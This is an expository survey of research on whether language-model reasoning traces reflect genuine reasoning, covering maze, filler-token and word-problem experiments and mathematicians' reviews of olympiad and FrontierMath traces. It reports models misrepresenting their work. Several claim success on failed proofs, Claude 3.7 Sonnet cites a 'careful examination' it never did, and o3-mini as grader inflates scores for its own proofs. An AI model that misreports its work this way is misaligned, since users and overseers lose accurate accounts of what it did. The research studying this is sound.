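Here g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds its free neighbors to the open list. Each operation becomes one line of the trace. A checking program can replay these lines and reject a trace that enters a wall, closes a cell that was not open, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

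The team trained one model of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and paths. They trained a second on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with a trace of a search through some other maze. They trained a third on only the mazes and paths. The team later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 mazes. The table shows how many test mazes each model solved.

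| Model | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Small, from scratch | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Small, from scratch | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
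| Qwen3-8B | Caves with loops | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

The small model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct ones and far better than the model trained without traces. In a second pair of small models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% and the model trained on correct traces scored 56.2%. When the team swapped only some of the traces, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one.

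Further training with outcome rewards, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, did not repair the traces. On the mazes with random walls, the accuracy of the model with correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the other kind of maze, this share stayed at 97 to 98%. Both results fit a training objective that does not depend on whether the trace is valid.

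Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty. In a related test, a model trained on mazes received 100 grids in which the start and the goal lay in open space. It solved 5 and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the position paper draws. On familiar mazes, when the model trained on correct traces found a correct path, its trace was also valid 97.7% of the time, which is a close connection. In a separate test on searches longer than any in training, the figure fell to about 52%. But the program rejects a trace of several thousand tokens for a single bad line, so an invalid trace may still record most of a sound search. Such errors can also mislead a model that relies on its trace. The swapped model may have done better because its traces were unrelated to the mazes it was solving, so it did not rely on them.

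The results for Qwen3-8B, the one model here that resembles a commercial language model, weaken this case. Training on swapped traces raised its accuracy slightly less than training on paths alone, so the benefit of irrelevant traces disappeared. Correct traces added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues still call the Qwen results largely consistent with the rest, because swapped traces raised accuracy far above the 1.3% measured before fine-tuning. They also note that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems.

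### Dots in place of words

An irrelevant trace might help because it lets the model do more computation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this by replacing the trace with a row of dots. A dot carries no information about the problem, but the model still runs all its layers at that position and can use the internal results at later positions.

The main task, 3SUM, asks whether any three of the given numbers have digits that sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. Among 05, 75, 22 and 13, the last three work, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A written trace for this task lists the sum of every pair and marks any pair that forms such a triple with a third number. The result for one pair doesn't depend on the result for another, so the model can process all the pairs at once. It can add a different pair at each dot in one layer, look for a third number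 that completes each triple in the next, and then check at the answer position whether there was a match at any dot.

A transformer with 34 million parameters learned to do this. Given 12 three-digit numbers, it was right every time with dots before the answer and 66% of the time, close to chance, when it had to answer immediately. In a second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs that add up to zero, but the numbers have been transformed and the transformation is revealed only at the end. The best model scored 95.1% with a written trace, 93.6% with filler that repeated the input between dots, and 78.7% with neither.

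The model needed special training to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues gave it 10 million examples, half with dots and half with the pair sums written out. When they trained it on dots alone, it reached about 71%, no better than when it answered at once. When they used written traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as steps in human reasoning usually do, the model failed to benefit from the dots in eight of nine runs. Reasoning models learn mostly from text with dependent steps like these, so they are unlikely to learn to use dots easily.

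Dots also have a theoretical limit. They add width to the computation but no depth, because the model never feeds a result back in at the first layer. Even if the number of dots grows as a polynomial in the length of the input, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class slightly larger than AC⁰ that contains only highly parallel problems. Dots therefore can't replace the trace on a problem like iterated squaring. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives a proof for one simple task, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. For an idealized transformer, a written trace only has to grow in proportion to the string, while the number of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

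Filler did not help early commercial models, but it helps some newer ones. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in code. Fixed sequences such as lists of animals raised accuracy by up to 13 points without special training, though the gain varied with the model, task and filler, and the models were still more accurate with a written trace. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains in the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, but only when the filler came after the question, as one would expect if the models use it to work on the question. *Think Fast* (2026), which covers a much wider set of benchmarks, found practically no effect from filler. Current models can evidently use meaningless tokens to do some work on a problem, but the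 benefit seems confined to a few kinds of task.

### School problems with checkable steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, 2026) brought the question closer to mathematics by using iGSM, a program that generates school word problems and records which quantities depend on which. In one problem, the solver must work out how many organs a salt marsh contains from facts about its manatees and their organs. The problem also mentions irrelevant walruses in an estuary. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23 to keep the numbers small.

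Each sentence of a trace defines one quantity. A checking program accepts the trace if:

- every name it uses has an earlier definition
- every step uses exactly the quantities that the problem requires
- the arithmetic is right
- the last step defines the quantity in the question

The team trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces without unnecessary steps. It tested them on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels beyond the training range. It trained other models on swapped traces or on answers alone.

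| Operations | Accuracy, valid traces in training | Share of those correct answers with an invalid trace | Accuracy, swapped traces | Accuracy, no traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

So even a model that had seen only valid traces often wrote invalid ones on unfamiliar, harder problems, including when its answer was right. On problems with 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces contained no error of form or arithmetic. Their errors showed only when the traces were compared with the problem, and usually a step had used the wrong quantity. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, a step can use the wrong one and still give the right total.

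The swapped traces did much worse here than in the mazes. Over the whole training range, the swapped model answered 82% of problems correctly, compared with 88% for the model without traces. Most of these problems were short. On the hardest problems, the swapped model did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%. The content of the trace therefore mattered a great deal in this setting, especially when the problem was too long to solve in one go.

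But the trace did not have to be readable throughout. The team took the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace and shuffled their tokens. A model trained on these traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, three times as many as the model without traces. The shuffled part still contained the names and values, and the remaining sentences were intact, so the trace could still contain useful information even though no reader would accept it as a derivation.

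Models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities they need, which earlier researchers took as evidence that the models plan. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, and the model mostly did so too, so which quantities a model computes depends heavily on its training traces. They also tested the original model on problems in which they had changed only the question. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and the extra steps mostly led toward the answer to the old question. This weakens the case for planning, but more than 96% of the model's correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps.

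Puduppully and colleagues say that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they did not measure faithfulness.

### Tokens as storage

The scrambled traces suggest that a model may need the information in its tokens without needing them to form an explanation. *State over Tokens* (2025) develops this idea by distinguishing how the model uses the tokens from how a person reads them as text. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one run of the model to the next, and their role in that computation may differ from their meaning in English.

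*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some evidence that the words carry no reasoning. When the researchers removed everything from the traces except numbers and symbols, accuracy hardly changed. Replacing each number with a single special token that stood for its whole value even improved results on five-digit multiplication, though it worsened them on another task with larger values.

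To count the regions made by drawing every chord between 40 points on a circle, a trace would have to store two totals, 780 chords and 91,390 crossings. A model could add these to the 1 region of the undivided circle and get 92,171 without explaining why every four points determine one crossing. But a proof of the formula needs that explanation, because later steps depend on it. Many intermediate results in a proof are statements in words, so experiments on arithmetic may understate how much the words matter in harder mathematics.

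### From small models to frontier models

The experiments show that a model can benefit from a trace that means nothing to a reader, but not that the traces of R1 or GPT-6.2 Astra are of this kind. The swapped-trace models had no chance to learn to use the content of a trace, because the traces in their training had nothing to do with the problems. A large language model has learned from ordinary text what follows from a sentence such as "there are 15 crossings". It would be odd if this sentence influenced the answer when a user typed it but not when the model wrote it. Irrelevant tokens did not help the Llama model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown. Its gains depended on examples of checking and backtracking.

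Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave Quanta a much blunter reply. He said he would put the word "scientific" in "big, big air quotes" for the critical papers of the previous summer. He singled out the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* and blamed its results on a training quirk that is gone from GPT-5.5 and later models. He thinks the models reason as a human would, and that anyone can see this in the chain of thought OpenAI released for its unit distance proof. His reply does not address the experiments on mazes and word problems. OpenAI also released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, and not the raw trace.

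Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes a position between the two. She told Quanta that training models to write a chain of thought improves their results, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed without loss. She leaves open the possibility that the rest contributes to the answer. She thinks how much faithfulness matters depends on how the model is used. Biologists rely on AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, although nobody can follow its computation. But people also want the right answer for the right reason, particularly in fields where they can't easily check the answer.

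Kambhampati advises checking the solution and giving the trace no weight as evidence. He cites a study by his group in which people saw a model's answer either alone or with its trace or a summary. Those who saw the trace or summary were more likely to accept wrong answers.

He does not consider his explanation settled. Like the other critics Quanta interviewed, he accepts that results from small open models may not hold for the newest ones. Puduppully and colleagues also call direct extrapolation from their models unwarranted. Outside researchers would need the raw traces to test the claim on frontier models, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish them.

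## What mathematicians find when they read traces on hard problems

Kambhampati advises giving a trace no weight as evidence about the model or as a reason to trust its answer. A mathematician can still judge whether the trace contains a sound argument. The leading companies rarely share raw traces with outside readers, but OpenAI gave some to Epoch AI in early 2025.

### Fourteen readers and 29 traces

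Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, report what fourteen mathematicians made of 29 traces from o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. Glazer had already remarked on the self-correction in these traces. The model got 13 of the problems right and 16 wrong. Besides commenting on the traces, the readers rated:

- how well the model brought in relevant mathematical results
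- how close a wrong solution came to being right
- how far a right solution followed the intended reasoning
- how human the reasoning looked, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human mathematician)

All the readers agreed the model was extremely knowledgeable. On about two-thirds of the traces, they gave it 3 out of 5 or better for bringing in relevant results. It often found the right theorem even when the problem's author had disguised which technique was needed, so Ho and colleagues concluded that it was not just reciting memorized solutions.

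Its memory for details was much worse. About 75% of the 29 traces, or roughly 22, contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. One reader noticed that the model would name a formula and then write "(…)" in place of the part it could not recall. Only 16 traces ended in a wrong answer, so at least about six of the correct ones must also have contained a hallucination. In those cases, either the error did not affect the answer or the model recovered from it.

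Some comments support the view that the model was searching. One reader called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" with a mathematician's curiosity, good at finding easy experiments that helped it understand the problem. It was also willing to do long calculations and write code. Other comments suggest that the search was shallow. One reader found that the model had a few favorite ideas and made no real progress once it had used them up. Another compared it to a keen graduate student who has read widely and can name many results but cannot extend them. These readers saw little sign that the model learned from failure, which strategic search requires.

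Ratings of how human the reasoning looked varied by reader and by trace. Curiosity and changes of approach looked human, but the endings sometimes did not. In some traces, the model announced its final answer and then rephrased the announcement repeatedly, occasionally stopping to redo some arithmetic. Ho and colleagues say people may be just as neurotic in private, but they doubt that human thought would look quite so repetitive.

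Only about 18% of the wrong solutions came very close to being right. One of these, on a problem about partitions (ways of writing a whole number as a sum), lacked only a final summation. FrontierMath's grading program would give it a zero, the same score as a trace that made no progress.

### Right answers from unproved conjectures

One reader complained mainly that the model did not try to prove what it discovered. In one trace it made a correct conjecture, applied it without attempting a proof, and got the right answer. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing", essentially guessing an answer without going through all the intended reasoning. They found it in "a substantial minority" of the traces with correct answers, while more than half showed none. If each of the 13 correct traces had one rating, at most six involved cheesing, and changing one rating would move the share by almost 8 percentage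 points.

Cheesing is possible because FrontierMath's answers are numbers or symbolic expressions that a program can compare with the known solution. Problem writers try to choose answers that nobody would guess by luck. This prevents a model from guessing the number, but it can still guess the rule that produces the number, such as the polynomial fitted to small cases in the circle problem. Picking the right conjecture still takes good mathematical judgment, but the problem was meant to test more than that.

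Epoch AI saw the same habit in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model that spends extra computation on each problem. Epoch's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, describes several attempts at a variant of a public FrontierMath sample problem. The solution needs a formula from a 2020 paper. In one attempt, the model recalled the formula but credited it to the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extrapolating.

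A model can also get a short answer right with an argument that fails completely. In a problem from the 2024 IMO, a snail must cross a large board with hidden monsters, and the goal is to find how many attempts it needs to be sure of succeeding. The answer, surprisingly, is 3. Epoch AI posed the problem ten times, and Deep Think answered 3 in four of them. Each of those four times, it sent the snail down two adjacent columns and then argued that some third attempt must succeed, without describing that attempt. Epoch showed that after these two attempts, no third attempt is guaranteed to succeed. The problem was public before the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model may have remembered the answer and written an argument to fit it.

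### How much the 29 traces can show

OpenAI ran o3-mini-high on a subset of FrontierMath with its own software around the model. Epoch received only some of the traces and did not have the code, so 13 out of 29 is not a reliable success rate. Ho and colleagues did not publish a measure of how well the readers agreed, so the split over how human the reasoning looked could come from differences between the traces or between the readers. The study also did not examine faithfulness, so a clean derivation shows only that the written argument was valid.

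Newer models have scored much higher. Deep Think set a record in 2025 with 29% on FrontierMath's first three tiers and 10% on Tier 4, the hardest. In September 2026 QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so a few of the answers counted as right or wrong in the 2025 survey may have been misjudged. Astra was graded the same way as o3-mini, so its score shows that it finds the right answers but not how many of them come with a proof.

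### Human judges and written proofs

Cheesing helps much less in a contest that asks for proofs, because the judges mark the argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), testing most of the models within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the written solutions without seeing the traces. Two of them graded each problem, out of 7 points.

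The best model, a May 2025 update of R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. The original R1 scored 2.0 and o3-mini 0.9. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 said it could not produce a rigorous solution.

Flawed logic was the most common error. The models also often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, the same mistake as in the doubling rule. o3-mini frequently called an essential step "trivial" and skipped it. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a problem's conditions, then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that bases rewards on a boxed final answer, which they say leads models to give one even when the problem asks for something else.

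The team also tested whether models could do the grading, giving each one the grading scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

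When o3-mini graded proofs, it gave its own nearly worthless ones almost half the available points and could not tell them from the best ones. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human ones, but it favored solutions by OpenAI's models. Studies that use a model to read traces therefore need people to check its verdicts, at least with models of this generation.

The human scores are now out of date. Later in 2025 xAI claimed 62% on the same USAMO for Grok 4 Heavy, a system in which several copies of the model work in parallel, but the company did its own grading. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, still reports gaps in the system's solutions to the two hardest problems. One solution included an inference that holds only for a finite number of points, although the problem has infinitely many. The other problem is to find a way to share whole cupcakes among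 people with different tastes. Grok 4 Heavy misapplied a theorem from geometry and proved only that the sharing works if the cupcakes can be cut.

### Shortcuts in Putnam solutions

A gap in the reasoning behind a right answer is harder to find than a failed proof. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American competition for university students. They used 215 problems, leaving out 111 whose answers were easy to guess, such as yes or no. They tested three reasoning models, including R1, and, from the same companies, three models that answer without a long trace.

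The team kept only solutions with a correct answer. A language model then picked out the steps on which the written argument depended, which may not be the steps that led the solving model to its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about whether each of these steps was an unacknowledged illogical shortcut. If all eight answers indicated such a shortcut, a researcher reviewed the solution.

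In one problem, the solver must find every positive whole number n for which positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

The correct answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which would require c² = 3.5. It then wrote that, "after careful examination of the constraints", there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, but the text contains no such examination.

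The missing argument for n = 2 is short. Every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. The equation therefore forces a and c to be multiples of 3, so b must be one too. Dividing all three by 3 gives a smaller solution, which can be divided again in the same way. Positive whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever, so there is no solution. A similar argument with even numbers covers every larger n.

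The reasoning models' correct solutions contained shortcuts less often than the other models' did, by 17.1 percentage points. Shortcuts also tended to recur on the same problems. When the team generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Memorization could explain some shortcuts, since a model can give a memorized answer without proving it, but the team also found shortcuts on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. Human review confirmed 14 of the 17 cases the procedure flagged on that exam.

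Arcuschin and colleagues call the shortcuts unfaithful partly because R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when asked in a separate conversation, labeled their own steps clearly illogical. This shows that the models could detect the flaw, but not that they had detected it while writing. The evidence that the arguments are invalid is much stronger, since anyone can check them. The team advises using a trace to discount a bad answer rather than to certify a good one.

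### Guessed symmetry and formal proof

Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, found similar gaps in solutions to OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They took the problems from printed magazines and textbooks so that models were less likely to have seen them. In one optimization problem, o3-mini assumed that two sides, b and c, were equal because swapping them left the problem unchanged, but it did not show that the best value occurs when they are equal. On a harder problem, a model made the same kind of assumption and answered 3081 when the correct answer was 2625.

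A simpler example shows why symmetry is not enough. Suppose x and y are at least 0 and add up to 10, and the task is to make x² + y² as large as possible. The problem treats x and y alike, but the symmetric choice of 5 and 5 gives only 50, the smallest possible value. Choosing 10 and 0 gives 100.

Sun and colleagues propose formal proof as a way to detect such guesses. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. Someone who writes the argument in Lean can't rely on an appeal to symmetry and has to either prove that b = c gives the best value or mark the gap with the word "sorry".

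They did not use this method to measure how often o3-mini guesses. Their 150 Lean problems are different from the 200 with numerical answers, and they tested specialized provers on them, the best of which solved 6.4% on a single attempt. A formal proof can confirm that an argument is complete, but failure in Lean is poor evidence of guessing because the model may have had trouble with the language. For one prover, 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, mostly because the model had reached its length limit.

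### Calculation in place of insight

Some solutions are correct and complete but show little insight. All nine correct solutions to the geometry problem in the 2025 USAMO, out of 44 attempts, relied on long algebraic calculations. Epoch's review of Grok 4 gives a smaller example from the 2025 AIME. The parabola y = x² − 4 turns by 60° around the origin, and the solver must find a point where the old and new curves meet. Grok 4 and other models wrote out the equation of the new curve and combined the two, which led to an equation of degree four:

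3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

A person might notice that, for this parabola, the rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. The required point lies on that line, so solving the quadratic x² − 4 = −√3x is enough. The long method is just as valid, and Epoch AI considers it more reliable when it works. The model applies a standard procedure to the end, which involves little search and no guessing.

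Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, tried to measure how often models use brute force, defined as trying possibilities until one works. They tested seven models on 242 mathematical and 236 logic puzzles from a puzzle website. All the models sometimes used brute force on puzzles whose published human solution did not, though stronger models did so less often. Hints reduced brute force, as did instructions to reason rigorously and avoid guesswork. The models used it more often on puzzles whose human solution they could not summarize accurately, which suggests that they fall back on it when they lack the key idea. But a model, o3, decided which solutions counted as brute force, so these rates depend on its judgment.

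In one of their examples, the solver must find a six-digit number. One long clue involves the sum of the number and five rearrangements of it, which turn out to be its other rotations. Every digit appears once in every position, so the total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution uses this clue first and narrows the possibilities quickly. o3 left it until last and used it only to test candidates. For 416723, it wrote out all six numbers and added them up to get 2,555,553, although it could have just multiplied 111,111 by the digit sum, 23.

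Brute force counts as a proof if the solver checks every possible case, but it leaves a gap if the solver checks only some cases and draws a conclusion about all of them.

### Guesses in the traces of a 2026 model

By 2026, models were working on problems no one had solved. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, credit Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and an internal version of OpenAI's Astra with ten results on longstanding problems. The low proof scores of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current ability. But the finished results reveal little about the traces that led to them.

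Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems and published excerpts from the traces of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. Many of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number. The prompt gives at most five significant digits of the number, and a program checks the model's formula against a reference value to as many as 20 digits.

In one excerpt, DeepSeek V4 Pro was looking for a formula for the volume associated with a certain knot. It tried several combinations of values of a special function, and none matched. It then wrote that it was going to fail, put together one more combination, labeled it a guess, and submitted it. The answer was wrong. This looks like guess-and-check, with little sign that one failure shaped the next attempt. But the trace is much easier to assess than Claude's claim of a careful examination, because DeepSeek said it was guessing.

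In another excerpt, the model put the value of an integral into an earlier expression and got ln 3 / (24π²), which it calculated as about 0.0046380. This matched the given digits, and the model wrote, "That confirms it perfectly!" If wrong formulas gave values spread evenly over all possible digits, about one in 90,000 would agree to five digits. The match is therefore strong support for a formula the model had reached by calculation, though it would be weak support for one a program had picked from millions of combinations, because dozens of wrong formulas would match too.

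To prevent such fitting, Wang and colleagues had another model check each answer and reject fitted formulas, as well as code that computed the number by a forbidden method such as numerical integration. The checker accepted 10 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and rejected another 50 that matched the required digits. A test of the digits alone would therefore have counted six times as many successes for this model. However, the checker can make mistakes, and breaking these rules is not the same as skipping a proof. The benchmark also produced new results from GPT-5.4 Pro, including a better upper bound in a problem about Ramsey numbers. Because OpenAI keeps that model's traces private, Wang and colleagues could only suggest why it might have chosen its formula.

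### Marking a trace claim by claim

The errors in these studies suggest a procedure for reading a trace. The reader starts from the final answer and works backward, listing the claims that the written argument needs. This avoids spending time on abandoned attempts, which can fill much of a long trace. Each claim then gets one of four marks:

- **Derived:** it follows from earlier claims, and the reader can check how.
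- **Recalled:** the model states it as a known result. The reader has to look it up and check that its conditions hold, since models misremember formulas and invent citations.
- **Tested on cases:** the model has checked particular examples. If these cover every possibility, the claim counts as derived.
- **Assumed:** the trace gives no adequate support for it. Phrases such as "by symmetry" and "trivially" are good places to look.

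When a trace draws a general rule from a few examples, the reader should mark the examples as tested and the step from them to the rule as assumed. The reader then checks whether the answer depends on an assumed claim. If it does, the trace has not established the answer, even if the answer is right. Two people should mark the trace separately and compare their results, because a single reader may miss a gap or see one where a specialist would not.

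Here is an invented trace for the circle problem with 40 points:

> Each new chord adds one region, plus one for every chord it crosses, so the total is 1 + chords + crossings. Each pair of the 40 points gives a chord, so there are 780 chords. With 4, 5 and 6 points I count 1, 5 and 15 crossings. These are C(4,4), C(5,4) and C(6,4), so 40 points give C(40,4) = 91,390 crossings. The total is 1 + 780 + 91,390 = 92,171.

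| Claim | Mark | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The total is 1 + chords + crossings | derived | yes |
| There are 780 chords | derived | yes |
| 4, 5 and 6 points give 1, 5 and 15 crossings | tested on cases | only as support for the next claim |
| n points always give C(n,4) crossings | assumed | yes |
| 1 + 780 + 91,390 = 92,171 | derived | yes |

The answer is right and most of the argument is sound, but it depends on an unproved pattern, so this is cheesing. The marks also show that the argument is missing a step from the derivation trace, that each set of four points fixes exactly one crossing. Adding this step makes the fourth claim derived and completes the argument.

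In the earlier guess trace, the model tests the counts 1, 2, 4 and 8 but assumes the doubling rule that its answer depends on. In the recall trace, the model recalls the opening remark but derives everything after it, so a reader would rightly accept the argument as valid.

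## Whether traces have the structure of a systematic search

Abandoned attempts are the best place to look for signs of a search, but marking only the claims behind a final answer leaves them out. If a model was searching, its trace should show which approaches it tried, how far it took each one, and where it went after a failure. Researchers draw the trace as a graph in which each point is a step and each line joins a step to the one it builds on.

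### Turning a trace into a graph

The text of a trace must first be divided into steps. Line breaks often don't fall where one thought ends and the next begins, so researchers look for words that tend to mark a turn, such as "wait" and "alternatively", and have a language model judge what happens there. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 4 Maverick to label each chunk of text as progress or review, showing it the five chunks before and the five after for context. The model's labels agreed with human ones 90% of the time. Separately, the paper used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a graph with the failed attempts colored. An attempt counts as failed if the solving model abandoned that branch, so a trace can reach a wrong answer without any failed steps.

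Four labels are enough for the circle problem. A step can start a new approach, continue one, check a result, or return to earlier work. Here is an invented trace with its labels:

| Step | Text | Label | Builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With 1, 2, 3 and 4 points I count 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. | new approach | the problem |
| 2 | It doubles, so try 2^(n−1). | continuation | 1 |
| 3 | Check six points: I count 31, not 32. That fails. | check | 2 |
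| 4 | Alternatively, draw the chords one by one. Each adds 1 region, plus 1 for every chord it crosses. | new approach | the problem |
| 5 | So the total is 1 + chords + crossings, and there are C(n,2) chords. | continuation | 4 |
| 6 | Wait, maybe it does double: 1, 2, 4, 8. | return | 1 |
| 7 | No, six points give 31. | check | 6 |
| 8 | Back to the chords. Each set of four points fixes one crossing, so there are C(n,4). | return | 5 |
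| 9 | The total is 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4). | continuation | 8 |
| 10 | Six points give 1 + 15 + 15 = 31, as I counted. | check | 9 and 3 |

Researchers can then measure the graph in several ways:

- number of distinct approaches: 2, extending a pattern and counting chords
- depth before abandonment: 3 steps for the pattern, and 2 for the chords before the model first leaves them
- repeated states: 2, because steps 6 and 7 repeat steps 2 and 3
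- share of steps on failed branches: 5 out of 10 (steps 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7)

Counting turn words would not distinguish step 4, which starts the approach that works, from step 6, which wastes two steps. The failed share counts step 3 as failed, even though step 10 uses the 31 regions found there.

### What a systematic search requires

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) sets three conditions for a systematic search. The problem must allow every move. The search must reach at least one solution. Every step must be necessary, so that removing it would break the sequence or lose a solution or a dead end. The circle trace fails the third condition because removing steps 6 and 7 would lose nothing.

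This standard doesn't quite match strategic search. A careful search that runs out of time fails it, and so does a mathematician who checks a sound step twice. On hard problems, nobody can list all the possible moves, so a good solver has to choose which ones to ignore.

Ignoring the wrong ones is costly, however, and Lu and colleagues use a simple model to show how costly. Picture a tree of two-way choices, d levels deep, with m solutions among the end points. At each level where the solver could miss a branch, it keeps the one it needs with probability q. Then:

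chance of success = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The term q^(d−1) is the chance of keeping every branch on the way to one particular solution. One minus that is the chance of missing it, and raising the result to the power m gives the chance of missing all m solutions. Suppose q is 95%. With one solution, the chance of success is 60% at a depth of 11, 8% at 51 and 0.6% at 101. With ten solutions, it is above 99.9% at a depth of 11, 55% at 51 and 6% at 101. A solver could therefore solve almost every short problem and few long ones without any change in how it works. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but in a real tree, solutions on the same branch are lost together, so the chance of success with ten solutions would be lower.

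The team tested actual models by asking them to write out every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items, and measured coverage, the share of orderings that a model found. Coverage fell for all six models as the number of orderings grew. It fell sooner for the smaller models, but eventually fell even for o3. This fits the formula, but there is a simpler explanation. Seven different items already have 5,040 orderings, so a model may stop because the answer is too long to write out, rather than because it has lost track of where it is in the search.

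The examples from other tasks are harder to explain away. In the 24 game, the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, the open model QwQ-32B alternated between the same two ideas, repeating the loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. One solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often such loops occur.

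### Leaving too early and coming back too often

Another fault is giving up a good approach too soon. Lu and colleagues noticed it but found it hard to define. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team at Tencent, had already tried to define it in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They found that on the 2024 AIME, QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 used 225% more tokens and switched approach 418% more often when they answered incorrectly than when they answered correctly. Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, so the team also asked whether the abandoned approaches would have worked.

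In one wrong answer, QwQ went through 25 lines of thought in 7,681 tokens. The first was sound, but QwQ abandoned it after 411 tokens and eventually guessed. An "underthinking" score measures the share of a wrong answer's tokens that come after the first promising line of thought ends, which was about 95% in this case. R1's average score was 37% on the 2024 AIME and 65% on the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

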